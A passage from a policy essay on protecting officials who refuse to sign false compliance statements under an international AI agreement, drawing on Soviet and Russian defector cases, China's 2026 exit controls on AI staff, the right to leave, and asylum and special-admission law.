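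Alibek staged the visits partly out of fear, but he writes that he also believed the United States had its own secret programme, so he saw deceiving American inspectors as a form of defence. In the earlier model, his cost of lying, *m*, was low. It rose in December 1991, when he joined a return visit to American sites and found disused buildings and civilian research. By his account, colleagues in Moscow still wanted to report evidence of an American weapons programme.

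He resigned from Biopreparat and the army in January 1992 and left for the United States with his family about nine months later. His resignation is the nearest thing to a refusal in any of the three cases, but I would be wrong to attribute it to the prospect of exile. He resigned a few weeks after the Soviet Union ceased to exist, when the state that might have punished him was in disarray.

The visit to America may have changed his mind more than any offer of asylum could have. This suggests that a haven state should let the other side's officers see for themselves that it is keeping the agreement.

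Boris Yeltsin's government admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had broken the treaty, more than two years after Pasechnik's defection. Alibek did not tell his story publicly until 1998. A verifier that depends on defectors may therefore learn of a violation years before it can prove it to others.

### The Moscow anti-doping laboratory

Of the three, Grigory Rodchenkov had the job closest to Lin's. As director of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, he was responsible for test results sent to an international body, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), and he repeatedly reported false ones.

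Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, investigated the laboratory for WADA. In his first report, published that July (WADA, 2016), he found that the laboratory worked within a "State-dictated failsafe system" that protected doped Russian athletes. When a first screening found a banned substance, the laboratory told the Ministry of Sport, which decided whether to protect the athlete. If the ministry chose to do so, the laboratory reported the sample as clean. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, staff swapped dirty urine samples for clean ones with the help of the FSB, Russia's security service.

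Rodchenkov was a willing participant who, by his own account, also developed a cocktail of steroids for athletes. According to the Sports Integrity Initiative, McLaren said that Rodchenkov was also an FSB agent and that the sports official Vitaly Mutko had appointed him director in 2012. A government that chooses its own signers can choose people like him, and an exit guarantee would matter little to them while things were going well.

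On 9 November 2015, WADA's *The independent commission report #1* (2015) accused Rodchenkov's laboratory of covering up doping and accused him personally of extorting money from athletes and destroying more than 1,400 samples. He lost his post within days. About a week later he flew to Los Angeles with the help of Bryan Fogel, an American making a documentary about doping. His wife and children stayed in Russia.

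He told his story to the New York Times in May 2016, after helping to falsify results for years. He had left six months earlier, when the scheme had begun to collapse and he was likely to take the blame. His case resembles those of the Syrian deserters who were driven more by fear for their own safety than by moral objection. It also fits what the model predicts when an officer can sign now and leave later without being much worse off for waiting.

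Russia rejected the findings. After the second report, the Ministry of Sport said that "there is no state support for doping", according to The Moscow Times' *First Anger Than Denial*, and the head of a Russian anti-doping commission denied that any organised system existed for falsifying results. In a legal critique of the first report, Ponkin (2016) objected to its reliance on emails and on press and television reports.

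Some of the dispute was about the word "state". McLaren (2016), in *The independent person 2nd report*, described an "institutional conspiracy" involving ministry officials, the laboratory and the FSB. He later accepted that this was not state-sponsored doping in the Russian sense of the term. The International Olympic Committee's own inquiry, led by the former Swiss president Samuel Schmid, confirmed systematic manipulation but found no documents proving that the highest state authorities had known of it (IOC, 2017).

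Later rulings show the limits of what one witness can prove. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 Russian athletes of doping at Sochi because the evidence against each of them individually was too weak, but it did not find that the scheme was invented. In December 2020 the same court found that someone had altered the Moscow laboratory's data before WADA received it in 2019, although it halved the penalty that WADA wanted. WADA's investigators said that the alterations, made more than three years after Rodchenkov had fled, included planted messages meant to discredit him.

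### Refusal without an exit

In all three cases, people who got out made their disclosures afterwards. None is known to have refused to give a false answer or report a false result because a foreign government had promised to take them in. Pasechnik and Rodchenkov did what they were told and left later. The Iraqi scientists were offered a way out in principle, but nobody used it. Alibek resigned over the programme, but no one had promised to take him in.

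Some people have refused at the moment of signing, but the clearest example comes from a country with independent courts and a free press. On 27 January 1986, Allan McDonald, who represented the rocket manufacturer Morton Thiokol at the Kennedy Space Center, refused to sign the recommendation to launch the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. A more senior manager signed instead. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people aboard. After McDonald told the presidential commission what had happened, Thiokol demoted him. Pressure from Congress helped get him reinstated.

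McDonald did not need a haven state. His refusal to sign did not stop the launch, because the form required a signature from Thiokol and someone else there could provide it. A compliance statement should therefore require the signatures of people named in advance, and the verifier should ask about any substitution.

Others faced far more danger and disclosed without an exit. Vil Mirzayanov worked at a Moscow chemical weapons institute, where his duties included preventing foreign inspectors from detecting its work. In 1991 and 1992, while still living in Moscow, he revealed that the institute was developing a new class of nerve agents. The authorities arrested him in October 1992 and dropped the case in 1994. Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, began sending WADA information in 2010, years before he left the country. WADA told him it had no power to investigate.

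These two men's cases suggest that some people will speak up without a guarantee, and that an exit may not be what is lacking. Stepanov had the courage to write and knew whom to write to, but for years the recipient couldn't act.

We can't infer from three cases how often an exit would produce a refusal, largely because of how the cases became known. Suppose that 100 officers in different countries are ordered to lie to inspectors and have some way out. Twenty find an excuse not to sign and quietly lose their jobs, 75 sign and stay, and five sign, leave and talk to journalists. A historian would find five defectors who had all signed first, and might conclude that exits never lead to refusals, even though 20 officers had refused. These numbers are invented, but the historical record is distorted in the same way because people who quietly refuse to sign seldom publish accounts of it.

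These accounts would also omit anyone the police caught on the way to an embassy and any deception that has not yet been exposed. Much of what we know about motives comes from Alibek and Rodchenkov, who had good reason to say they left out of conscience.

The cases also over-represent people who could easily cross the border. Pasechnik was already in Paris on business, and Rodchenkov took an ordinary flight. Neither needed a foreign government to get him out of a country that had taken away his passport.

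## Leaving the country with one's family

Lin, the officer in Hangzhou, probably couldn't take an ordinary flight abroad as Rodchenkov did. In 2026 the Chinese government reportedly began requiring leading AI staff at private companies to get approval before traveling abroad, and it later extended the requirement to some of their spouses and children. A haven state can offer Lin a visa, a home and a salary, but it can't control who is allowed to leave China.

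### China's travel controls in 2026

Most public information about the permits comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. In May they said that government agencies had begun telling startup founders, researchers and executives at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to seek approval before travelling, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people by how important their work is to the country, not only by seniority or employer. Some AI engineers already had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission.

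The extension to families came to light on 28 September. According to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need Beijing's approval even for short trips. Departments had already notified several people, but Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the requirement covers the family of everyone on the list. Relatives of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state firms have faced similar limits for years, and the government now applies them to private companies too.

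The industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment, and neither report cites a published rule on who needs a permit. Lin might therefore learn about being on the list only from an official.

Xinhua's *受权发布丨国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026) gives the official text of the 19 articles on border control from the State Council, China's cabinet, which took effect on 15 September. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce department and other authorities stop a citizen from leaving if the person breaks rules on export control or technology trade in ways that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security". The article limits bans for other offences, such as crossing the border illegally, to between six months and three years, but it sets no limit for technology cases. Article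 6 requires the authorities to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, unless telling them could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Because of that exception, Lin could first learn of a ban at passport control.

Officials have tried to calm public worry about the rules. Beijing News' *出境将全面收紧，普通人出境变难”系误读新规* (2026) reports a statement credited to the Ministry of Justice that people travelling for tourism, family visits, business or study could get their documents as usual. The Cyberspace Administration said the rules were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官方：“出境将全面收紧”“闭关锁国”是误读新规* reports that the agency also called fears of closed borders a misreading and promised that anyone officials advised against travelling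 would get written reasons and a chance to appeal. These assurances may well be accurate for ordinary travellers, but they concern the published rules and do not mention permits for AI staff.

An officer who silently leaves the signature line blank exports no technology, so Article 4 does not seem to apply. *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), from the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC, interprets the article more broadly, as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken an export rule. The article's wording is narrower than that, but the government doesn't need the broader interpretation, because the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, already lets State Council departments stop citizens from leaving if they may endanger national security and interests. In March 2026, six months before the new rules took effect, the authorities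 reportedly barred two co-founders of the AI company Manus from leaving while they investigated its $2 billion sale to Meta.

Disclosure is more likely to fall under Article 4, and a proposal from October could make that even more likely. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list, including computing clusters and the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds. Temporary measures, described in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, already require companies to register before exporting such technologies. If the draft becomes final, more of what Lin knows could count as controlled technology, and explaining it to a foreign verifier could count as an illegal export. An AI agreement would need a clause exempting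 information that signers give to the verifier.

The travel controls seem to be a response to recruitment by rival employers, not to treaties. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian Computer Society that China understandably wanted to keep people whom American companies might offer tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. He said China had been good at bringing AI talent home, but "it now seems these might be one way journeys". The same controls would apply to an officer who refuses to sign a false compliance statement.

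Needing permits for family members makes a successful exit less likely. In the earlier model, Lin needed at least an 87.5% chance of getting out to refuse to sign, and a route with four steps, each 97% likely to succeed, offered 88.5%. If Lin won't leave without a spouse and child, and there is a 90% chance that their permits are granted, the chance of getting out falls to about 80%, which is too low for Lin to refuse.

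Even relatives who are free to go may not want to. HK01's *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？*, citing Reuters, reports that in 2024 Microsoft offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China a transfer to the United States or one of three other Western countries. Only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers left Microsoft for Chinese universities and companies, where they could do advanced research and stay close to their families. The engineers offered transfers had jobs waiting abroad and could presumably have visited home, whereas Lin might never be able to return.

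### Soviet exit visas and relatives left behind

All Soviet citizens needed an exit visa for each trip abroad, which usually required a reference from their workplace and the approval of Communist Party officials. Officials seldom let a whole family visit the West together, so most travellers had family at home to return to.

Under a 1934 Soviet law, if a soldier fled abroad, adult relatives who lived with him faced five years' exile in Siberia, even if they had known nothing about it. The criminal codes adopted after Stalin's death dropped that punishment but still treated refusing to return from abroad as treason, punishable by at least ten years in prison or by death. The state now usually put pressure on relatives by taking away their jobs or denying them exit visas.

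The chess grandmaster Viktor Korchnoi defected in Amsterdam in 1976. The Soviet authorities would not let his wife and son leave until 1982, and they sent the son to a labour camp for avoiding military service. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had spied for Britain, escaped in 1985 without his wife and two daughters, who could not join him until 1991. Each family spent six years apart, although both men were famous and had powerful supporters abroad.

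In the model, Lin's loss from exile rose from 20 to 35 when a parent stayed behind, which made it greater than the loss from signing. Six years away from a spouse and child could easily be worse, and then Lin would not refuse to sign even if sure of escaping alone. A haven state can't promise to reunite the family, because the government Lin has just defied decides whether the relatives may leave. The haven state can promise to admit them whenever they arrive and to keep raising their case.

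The Soviet Union could refuse to let people emigrate on secrecy grounds long after they had left secret work. Alexander Lerner, a prominent specialist in cybernetics, applied to emigrate in 1971 and left in 1988. Outside pressure had some effect on Soviet policy, though not a steady one. In 1974 the United States passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which tied normal trade terms to freedom of emigration. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to 13,000 in 1975, rose to 51,000 in 1979 and dropped below 1,000 in 1984. Trade penalties might eventually help Lin's family, but not before Friday's deadline.

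China's controls are much narrower, since most Chinese citizens can travel, and Bloomberg describes the family requirement as short of an outright ban. But for people on the list, the state similarly decides on each trip, and it can let the officer leave while keeping the children in the country.

### The right to leave and its security exception

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty adopted in 1966, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. The restriction must also be consistent with the covenant's other rights.

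The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said in its General Comment 27 (1999) that stopping someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets fails the test of necessity. This limits the security exception, which otherwise looks wide enough to cover anyone who knows about a secret training programme. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion under its own convention in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), after Russia refused a travel passport to a former rocket engineer. The court pointed out that someone who wants to pass on secrets can do so without going abroad.

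Article 12 protects each member of a family separately. The state might argue that Lin knows too much to travel, but that hardly applies to a ten-year-old. If the real purpose of holding the child is to make Lin come back, the restriction is hard to justify as necessary in the sense the covenant requires.

These arguments would do little to help someone leave China. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so it has no treaty obligation to follow Article 12. Ratification might not help much anyway, since the Soviet Union ratified the covenant in 1973 and still required exit visas. Article 12 also gives nobody the right to enter another country, so Lin needs a haven state as well as permission to leave.

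The AI agreement could itself include the committee's rule. Each party would promise not to use what a signer knows as a reason to stop the signer or a close relative from travelling to a signing. The agreement could then add a consequence that the covenant lacks, leaving the compliance statement unsigned if the government stops the signer from travelling.

### An American officer without a passport

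The Lin in San Francisco and Lin's family can travel without asking the government first, but the government can revoke a passport. In 1979 the State Department revoked the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany who had begun a campaign to expose the agency's officers and sources. The Supreme Court upheld the revocation 7–2 in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), ruling that the secretary of state may revoke a passport when the holder's activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. The government had to give reasons and offer a prompt hearing only after the revocation.

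Agee had disclosed secrets, so his case is weaker authority against someone who merely declines to sign. The government could still argue that a rival would learn where to look from a missing signature on a form in Geneva. American law generally requires citizens to carry a valid passport when they leave the country, so revoking a passport can keep someone from leaving as well as strand someone abroad.

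The case of Edward Snowden, a contractor who gave journalists classified documents about American surveillance, shows how hard it can be to reach a safe country. The State Department revoked his passport in June 2013, around the time he flew from Hong Kong to Moscow. He spent 39 days in the transit area of Sheremetyevo airport. WikiLeaks said he had asked 21 countries for asylum, and several replied that he would have to apply from their own territory. Bolivia, Nicaragua and Venezuela offered to take him, but he had no safe way to get there. On 2 July the Bolivian president's plane, on its way home from Moscow, had to land in Vienna after several European countries reportedly refused it passage because of a rumour that Snowden was on board. The United States said it would give him a passport valid only for a direct return home. Russia gave him temporary asylum on 1 August.

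Three governments had publicly offered him asylum, but he lacked a usable travel document and a route that avoided the territory and airspace of American allies. An exit guarantee for an American officer would have to provide both in advance. It would also need a haven state able to withstand pressure from Washington, and most such states are rivals of the United States. An officer who fled to one of them would look like a spy, which would make the refusal to sign easier to discredit.

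If Lin refused without disclosing anything, Lin would be in a better position than Snowden, because the United States would have little to charge Lin with and so little basis for demanding extradition. Lin's family would also be better off than Gordievsky's, since the American government did not stop Snowden's partner from joining him in Moscow in 2014.

### Signing outside the country

An agreement could arrange for officers to be abroad before they have to decide whether to sign. Alternatively, the verifier could have an office in each country, with a private room where officers sign. This would be cheap and fairly easy for governments to accept, and it would keep officials from standing over the signer, but an officer who refused would still be in their own country.

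Signing in a neutral country avoids that. Lin would fly to Geneva or Vienna, enter the room and either sign or ask for help. The home government could prevent this only by keeping Lin at home, and the verifier would see that Lin had not come. The authorities may impose an exit ban without telling even the person banned, but it would still leave a gap in the paperwork that the other parties could question.

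The burden of travel is small. If a country has ten developers with five signers each, quarterly statements require 200 journeys a year. The agreement should settle the place, dates and transport beforehand, since the UN had the power to take Iraqi scientists abroad for interviews but never used it. The agreement should also require the host country to admit every signer. In 1988 the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa to address the UN in New York, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva.

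Boris Bondarev, a counsellor who worked on arms control at Russia's mission to the UN in Geneva, resigned publicly in May 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. Moscow could dismiss and denounce him, but it couldn't stop him at a border because he was already abroad, and he remained in Switzerland. His case only partly matches Lin's, since no government had ordered him to sign a false compliance statement. But he did refuse to go on serving while in a country where refusing was legal and Moscow did not control the police.

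Being abroad made it possible for Bondarev to refuse, but he still waited three months after the invasion before resigning. Very few Russian diplomats followed him in public, although many were stationed in countries that might have taken them in. Some no doubt supported the war, and others had relatives or property in Russia.

A government that has to send its signers to Geneva will also adapt, for example by sending an official on the flight with them. Naming the signers in advance makes it harder to replace a doubtful officer, but the government can still keep that officer's children at home.

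One answer is to count Lin's signature as valid only if Lin's spouse and children were also outside the country when Lin signed. The government could then not keep them at home without invalidating the statement, and Lin would not have to ask for them to come, a request that might look suspicious. The rule would have to cover every signer in every country, since applying it only to Chinese signers would insult China and leave American officers without the same protection.

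The condition would be a nuisance. Suppose five signers each have a spouse and one child, and each of the 15 travellers has a 2 per cent chance of missing a given date through illness or an exam. At least one person would be absent from 26 per cent of signings. The verifier would need to offer a second date a few weeks later and treat only repeated absences as a warning. The agreement would also have to define a family. If it included parents and adult siblings, some signings would become large and expensive, but if it left them out, the government could threaten them instead. Some relatives would not want to go, and it would be wrong to force them to travel to protect someone else's freedom to refuse.

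### Routine visits by all staff

If only five signers travel, their trips draw attention to them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks et al., 2025), which sets out several ways to check compliance using both hardware and personnel, suggests that staff in general visit the verifier routinely, so that a person with something to report would not stand out. If only worried employees visited, the government could use the visitor list to identify suspects. If all 300 people in a division visited once a year and one of them disclosed a violation, the government would have 300 possible sources.

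The visits would give much more protection to officers who make disclosures than to officers who refuse to sign, because the government can see whose signature is missing. The verifier could hide who refused by collecting the statements in private and announcing only whether the set was complete, but the government would still have only five suspects. If one of them stayed abroad afterwards, it would know who had refused.

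Staff visits could still help signers indirectly. A government that routinely lets hundreds of employees travel with their families would find it harder to explain why one officer's daughter had to stay behind. The visits would also let employees meet the verifier's staff and judge whether they seem competent before any employee had to depend on the guarantee.

Bringing in 10,000 frontier researchers once a year would mean about 200 visitors a week, which an international organisation could manage. Getting governments to agree would be harder, because one that makes AI executives ask permission for a short holiday is unlikely to want its whole research workforce travelling abroad every year. Visits to an office inside the country would be easier to negotiate and would still give some cover to researchers who disclose something, but they wouldn't bring anyone closer to a haven.

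### Safe-conduct papers and embassy shelter

A safe-conduct is a state's written promise to let a named person pass unharmed. Under an AI agreement, each government could issue one to everyone who signs compliance statements, and to their close relatives, before the first statement is due. Border guards would then have instructions to let them through, and a government that stopped them would be breaking its written promise. However, the government that issued a safe-conduct could also cancel it.

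Giving signers an international legal status would make cancellation harder to justify. A 1946 UN convention grants certain immunities to "experts on missions", people who work for the UN without being its officials. A UN body asked one such expert, the Romanian Dumitru Mazilu, to write a report on human rights and youth, but Romania kept him from travelling to Geneva and said he was ill. In December 1989 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the convention applied to him, and that experts could in principle rely on their immunities even against their own state. He was still in Romania when the court gave its opinion, a week before the government that had held him there fell for unrelated reasons.

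An officer who can't reach the border might go to an embassy. Local police may not enter one without permission, so the officer would be safe for as long as the embassy agreed to keep them, but the government might not let them travel from there to the airport. The Peruvian politician Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre entered the Colombian embassy in Lima in January 1949, after a failed uprising. Colombia claimed the right to decide for itself that he was a political refugee and asked Peru for a safe-conduct. In the *Asylum* case (1950), the International Court of Justice found that Peru did not have to accept Colombia's decision or let him leave. The court ruled the next year that the asylum should end but that Colombia need not hand him over, which left the two governments to negotiate a solution. He stayed in the embassy for five years.

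Latin American states responded with the Caracas Convention on Diplomatic Asylum in 1954. Under the convention, the sheltering state decides whether the person faces political persecution, and the local state must promptly grant a safe-conduct when the sheltering state asks for the person to be allowed to leave. Lin would need this rule, but neither China nor the United States is a party to the convention. An AI agreement could adopt a narrow version that covered only named signers and their families, and only after a refusal. A government would then have to accept foreign shelter for perhaps a few dozen officers rather than for its citizens in general. A state that expects to cheat would still have strong reason to oppose it.

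Without such a rule, the outcome depends on what the two governments can agree. In April 2012 Chen Guangcheng, a blind legal activist who had escaped from house arrest, took shelter in the American embassy in Beijing while his wife and two children remained outside. He left for a hospital after six days, on 2 May, and later said he had heard that the authorities would send his family back to their home province if he stayed in the embassy. His case was already world news when the American secretary of state arrived in Beijing for talks that same day. On 19 May Chen flew to the United States with his wife and children. His nephew, who had injured officials when they broke into the family home looking for Chen, stayed in China, where a court sentenced him to more than three years in prison.

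## Asylum and special admission

Chen entered the United States as a student, on terms that two governments had worked out in a hurry. Lin would need a firmer right to stay permanently. Most countries offer that through asylum, which is based on the 1951 Refugee Convention. The convention defines a refugee as someone who is outside their own country and has a well-founded fear of persecution there because of race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. The person must also be unable to rely on their own country's protection, or unwilling to because of that fear. An officer who refuses to sign a false compliance statement easily meets some of these conditions but would have difficulty meeting others.

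### Outside the country and afraid to return

A refugee must be outside their own country, so a Chinese officer can't qualify while still in Hangzhou. An officer who refuses to sign in Geneva already meets that condition, and a person can become a refugee because of something they do abroad. This is another reason to hold signings in a neutral country. The Refugee Convention forbids states to return refugees to danger, but it doesn't give anyone a visa to reach safety.

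An asylum applicant need not show that persecution is likely, as the US immigration appeals board explained in *Interim Decision #3127*, an Afghan case. The Supreme Court had suggested in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) that a one-in-ten chance could be enough. A separate form of protection, which the government must grant to those who qualify, requires the applicant to show that persecution is more likely than not. The applicant bears the burden of proof in both cases, as the U.S. Department of Justice sets out in its *Misola v. INS opposition*.

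The low threshold helps Lin, since nobody knows what China would do to an officer who refused to sign and said nothing. But Lin would still need evidence, and the first officer to refuse would have no earlier case to cite.

The Lin in San Francisco would probably be refused asylum. Losing a job and a security clearance seldom counts as persecution, and tribunals presume that a democracy with working courts can protect its own citizens.

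### Punishment for an ordinary crime

Refugee law does not protect people from ordinary prosecution. If Lin had told a foreign verifier where the secret programme was running, China could charge Lin under its secrecy laws, and the haven state has secrecy laws too. Lin would have to show something more, such as a political motive for the charge or a grossly excessive sentence. The Afghan decision, *Matter of Izatula*, would help Lin somewhat. The board held that punishing a man for aiding rebels would be persecution rather than ordinary prosecution, because Afghans then had no peaceful way to change their government. Lin could argue that China likewise offers no lawful way to object to a secret state programme, although leaking secrets to a foreign body is different from aiding a rebellion.

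An officer who refuses to sign but discloses nothing has broken no ordinary criminal law, so a prison sentence for refusing would look much more like persecution than one for disclosure. But the officer would have difficulty proving that they would be imprisoned. Disclosure makes the danger easier to prove, but it also gives the home government a conventional crime to charge.

Lin's earlier work could cause a separate problem, because part of the banned programme ran on Lin's machines. The convention excludes anyone if there are serious reasons to suspect them of a crime against humanity. In a footnote, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries explore extending that category to researchers who deliberately develop superintelligence at humanity's expense. If countries did so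 without exempting people who refuse to continue, they could exclude the officers they want to attract.

### Whether a blank line is a political opinion

Lin would probably struggle most to connect the punishment to a political opinion. Canadian law defines political opinion broadly. In the Federal Court of Canada's *Klinko v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (2000), Klinko, a Ukrainian importer, had joined five other businessmen in filing a complaint about widespread corruption among officials. He was then beaten, his property was damaged, and the police arrested him for questioning. The refugee board believed him but did not consider the complaint political, because Ukraine opposed corruption and had convicted 9,000 officials of economic crimes in 1996. The appeal judges held instead that an opinion is political if it concerns any matter in which the machinery of the state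 may be engaged, even if the government shares the opinion.

The *Klinko* ruling would help Lin, because a government that cheats on an AI agreement will keep declaring in public that it wants every compliance statement to be true. Lin wants the same thing, so the two would have no political disagreement under the refugee board's reasoning, but they could under *Klinko*. However, Klinko had signed a complaint, whereas Lin has only left a form unsigned. The judges also didn't grant Klinko refugee status, but sent the case back to determine whether Ukraine could protect the family or whether the family could live safely elsewhere in the country.

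Two weeks later, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit took a similar view in *Grava v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (2000). Dionesio Grava, a customs officer in the Philippines, had exposed smuggling by his supervisors three times and testified against one of them in defiance of orders. He received death threats, and someone poisoned his dog and monkey. The court held that refusing to go along with government corruption can express a political opinion, even if the person has no political theory. The main question was whether Grava had opposed a governing institution or only a few corrupt individuals. Lin's position on that question is strong because the order to lie comes from the government.

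American law has since become stricter. In 2005 Congress required applicants to show that a protected ground, such as political opinion, was "one central reason" for the harm. In *Matter of N-M-* (2011), the Board of Immigration Appeals applied that test to facts very close to Lin's. A Colombian woman at a state medical agency had refused to falsify statistics and to certify payment for unfinished work, and anonymous callers threatened to kill her and her son. An immigration judge granted her asylum, but the board sent the case back, ruling that retaliation for opposing corruption is not enough by itself.

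The board relied on *INS v. Elias-Zacarias* (1992), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a Guatemalan who had resisted recruitment by guerrillas. He had not shown that they would persecute him for his political opinions rather than simply for refusing to fight. Lin has the same difficulty, because the official who visits may only want five signatures by Friday and have no interest in Lin's opinions.

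Some of the factors listed in *N-M-* help Lin's case. Opposition to corruption is more likely to count as political when the corruption is entrenched in the ruling party or tied to senior officials, and a secret state programme plainly involves senior officials. But judges may also consider whether the applicant denounced the wrongdoing in public or at work, so a silent refusal would weaken the claim. Lin could strengthen it by telling the official exactly why the statement is false, but that would make the weeks before departure more dangerous.

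Lin's motive matters too. The Board of Immigration Appeals noted that someone who refuses to doctor accounts for fear of jail is not expressing a political opinion. Yet a compliance law modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley would deliberately create that fear. Lin might refuse partly out of conscience and partly because a later government could prosecute, and a lawyer opposing the claim would ask about the second reason. Lin could still win if the government believed the refusal was political, whatever Lin's reasons were.

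### Soldiers who refuse to take part in crimes

Under European Union law, persecution can include punishing someone for refusing to serve in a conflict where the service would involve war crimes or similar acts. This rule covers only military service. Andre Shepherd, an American helicopter mechanic stationed in Germany, left his unit in 2007 to avoid returning to Iraq and later applied for asylum in Germany.

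In *Shepherd* (C-472/13, 2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the rule can protect support staff as well as combat troops. Their work need only be reasonably likely to provide indispensable support for war crimes, even if the crimes have not happened yet. But refusing must be the soldier's only way to avoid taking part, so a claim will normally fail if the soldier could have applied for conscientious objector status and didn't. A German court rejected Shepherd's claim in 2016.

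Lin's signature resembles a mechanic's work because it supports a wrong others carry out. In a 2020 case about a Syrian conscript, the Court of Justice also found a strong presumption that refusing military service under these conditions is linked to one of the convention's grounds. An equivalent presumption would spare Lin most of the argument in *N-M-*.

But Lin is a civilian, there is no armed conflict, and neither a false compliance statement nor an illegal training run is a war crime. A tribunal might also ask why Lin didn't resign, although resigning in Hangzhou would have left Lin under travel restrictions. A European tribunal would have to read this rule very broadly to apply it to Lin, though it could still protect Lin under the general definition of persecution. Legislators would do better to write a separate rule for compelled false attestations.

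### The asylum clause in the draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would protect "Covered Whistleblowers", people who in good faith give the coalition or any member country credible information about a violation. Planned and attempted violations count, as does falsifying declarations. Member countries would offer these people and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, provide safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate secure transit. They would also have to prevent retaliation, including imprisonment and restrictions on movement.

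On paper, this covers much of what Lin needs. The travel promise would bind the cheating government as well as the haven state, so stopping a protected person at the airport would be a further violation of the agreement. But the clause does not say which country must take the person, who decides whether the information is credible, or how quickly. Every country could wait for another to act. "Humanitarian protection" might also mean a permit that expires after a year.

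An officer who only declines to sign probably doesn't qualify. Lin's lawyer could argue that a missing signature is itself information, but it can have innocent causes. If Lin added the sentence "An official told me to sign this and it is false", that would almost certainly be information about an attempted falsification. It would also turn the refusal into a disclosure, which carries heavier penalties. Lin's family has a similar problem, since the draft extends whistleblower status to relatives who help with the disclosure or are in danger because of it, and Lin hasn't made a disclosure by only declining to sign.

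A web version of the clause, *Article X*, uses the more binding "shall". One sentence in the same style would close the gap:

> If a named signer declines to give an attestation required by this Agreement, Parties shall treat the signer as a Covered Whistleblower and shall protect the signer's Associated Persons from the moment of refusal, even if the signer gives no reason or other information.

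The original wording requires credible information because an officer could otherwise refuse to sign a true statement in order to emigrate. A scheme that drops this requirement needs some other check on false claims.

Scher and colleagues call the 1951 Refugee Convention a possible framework but say that an amendment or supplementary agreement may be needed to make AI whistleblowing a qualifying cause of persecution. The court decisions suggest they are right, and the need is greater for officers who only refuse to sign. Amending the convention would involve well over a hundred countries. A supplement would be much easier, because any state may protect more people than the convention requires.

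In 1996, with China's one-child policy in mind, the US Congress provided by statute that people persecuted for refusing a forced abortion or sterilisation, or for other resistance to coercive population control, count as persecuted for their political opinion. A haven state could adopt a similar rule for officers punished for refusing to sign a false statement. Judges would then not have to work out what the official thought of Lin's politics, though they would still decide the case after Lin arrived.

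### Special routes into the United States

Governments have also admitted useful or endangered foreigners outside the ordinary asylum process. The three American routes below differ in ways that matter for an exit guarantee.

| Route | Who decides | Limit | Family | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary asylum | Asylum officers and immigration judges | None | Spouse and children can receive the same status | Often years |
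| CIA Act of 1949, section 7 | CIA director, attorney general and immigration commissioner together | 100 people a year | Immediate family, counted in the 100 | No fixed time |
| Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 | Immigration authorities | 750 scientists in total, later 950 | Spouse and children, outside the limit | No special deadline |
| Special visas for Afghan employees | Embassy leadership, then a consular officer | Total set by Congress | Spouse and children, outside the limit | Nine-month target, often years |

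The 1949 power grew out of promises that American intelligence officers could not keep. The CIA's draft history *Essential to the Furtherance of the National Intelligence Mission* (2007) describes the case of Zsolt Aradi, a Hungarian who worked for American intelligence in Italy during the war and wanted to emigrate. His American colleagues vouched for him, but in November 1946 he was still number 202 on the Hungarian immigration quota. He and his family did not leave Germany until the spring of 1948. A staff memorandum of September 1946 had warned that "no official of the United States Government can guarantee entry" to any foreigner. It added that people had taken such promises at face value, which had seriously embarrassed the organisation.

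The Act solved this by letting three officials admit a particular person for permanent residence, regardless of the usual immigration rules, if they agreed that the person's entry was in the interest of national security or essential to the intelligence mission. Lin could meet the national-security test without handing over any secrets.

However, the annual limit of 100 people includes relatives, so it would cover only 33 families of three, and they would compete with the CIA's own defectors for places. If ten developers had five signers each, the 50 signers and their families would come to 150 people. They are unlikely to all refuse in the same year, but a haven state shouldn't promise more places than it has.

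The 1992 Act let scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states immigrate without a job offer if they had expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields. Scher and colleagues cite its ceiling of 750 visas as a precedent but don't say how many scientists used them. Congress let the programme lapse in 1996, then revived it in 2002 and raised the ceiling to 950. The increase may mean that scientists had used most of the first 750.

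The Act selected people for what they knew. A similar law for AI would admit Lin whether or not Lin had refused to sign anything, so it would do little to encourage refusal.

### Afghan employees and a promise that lapsed

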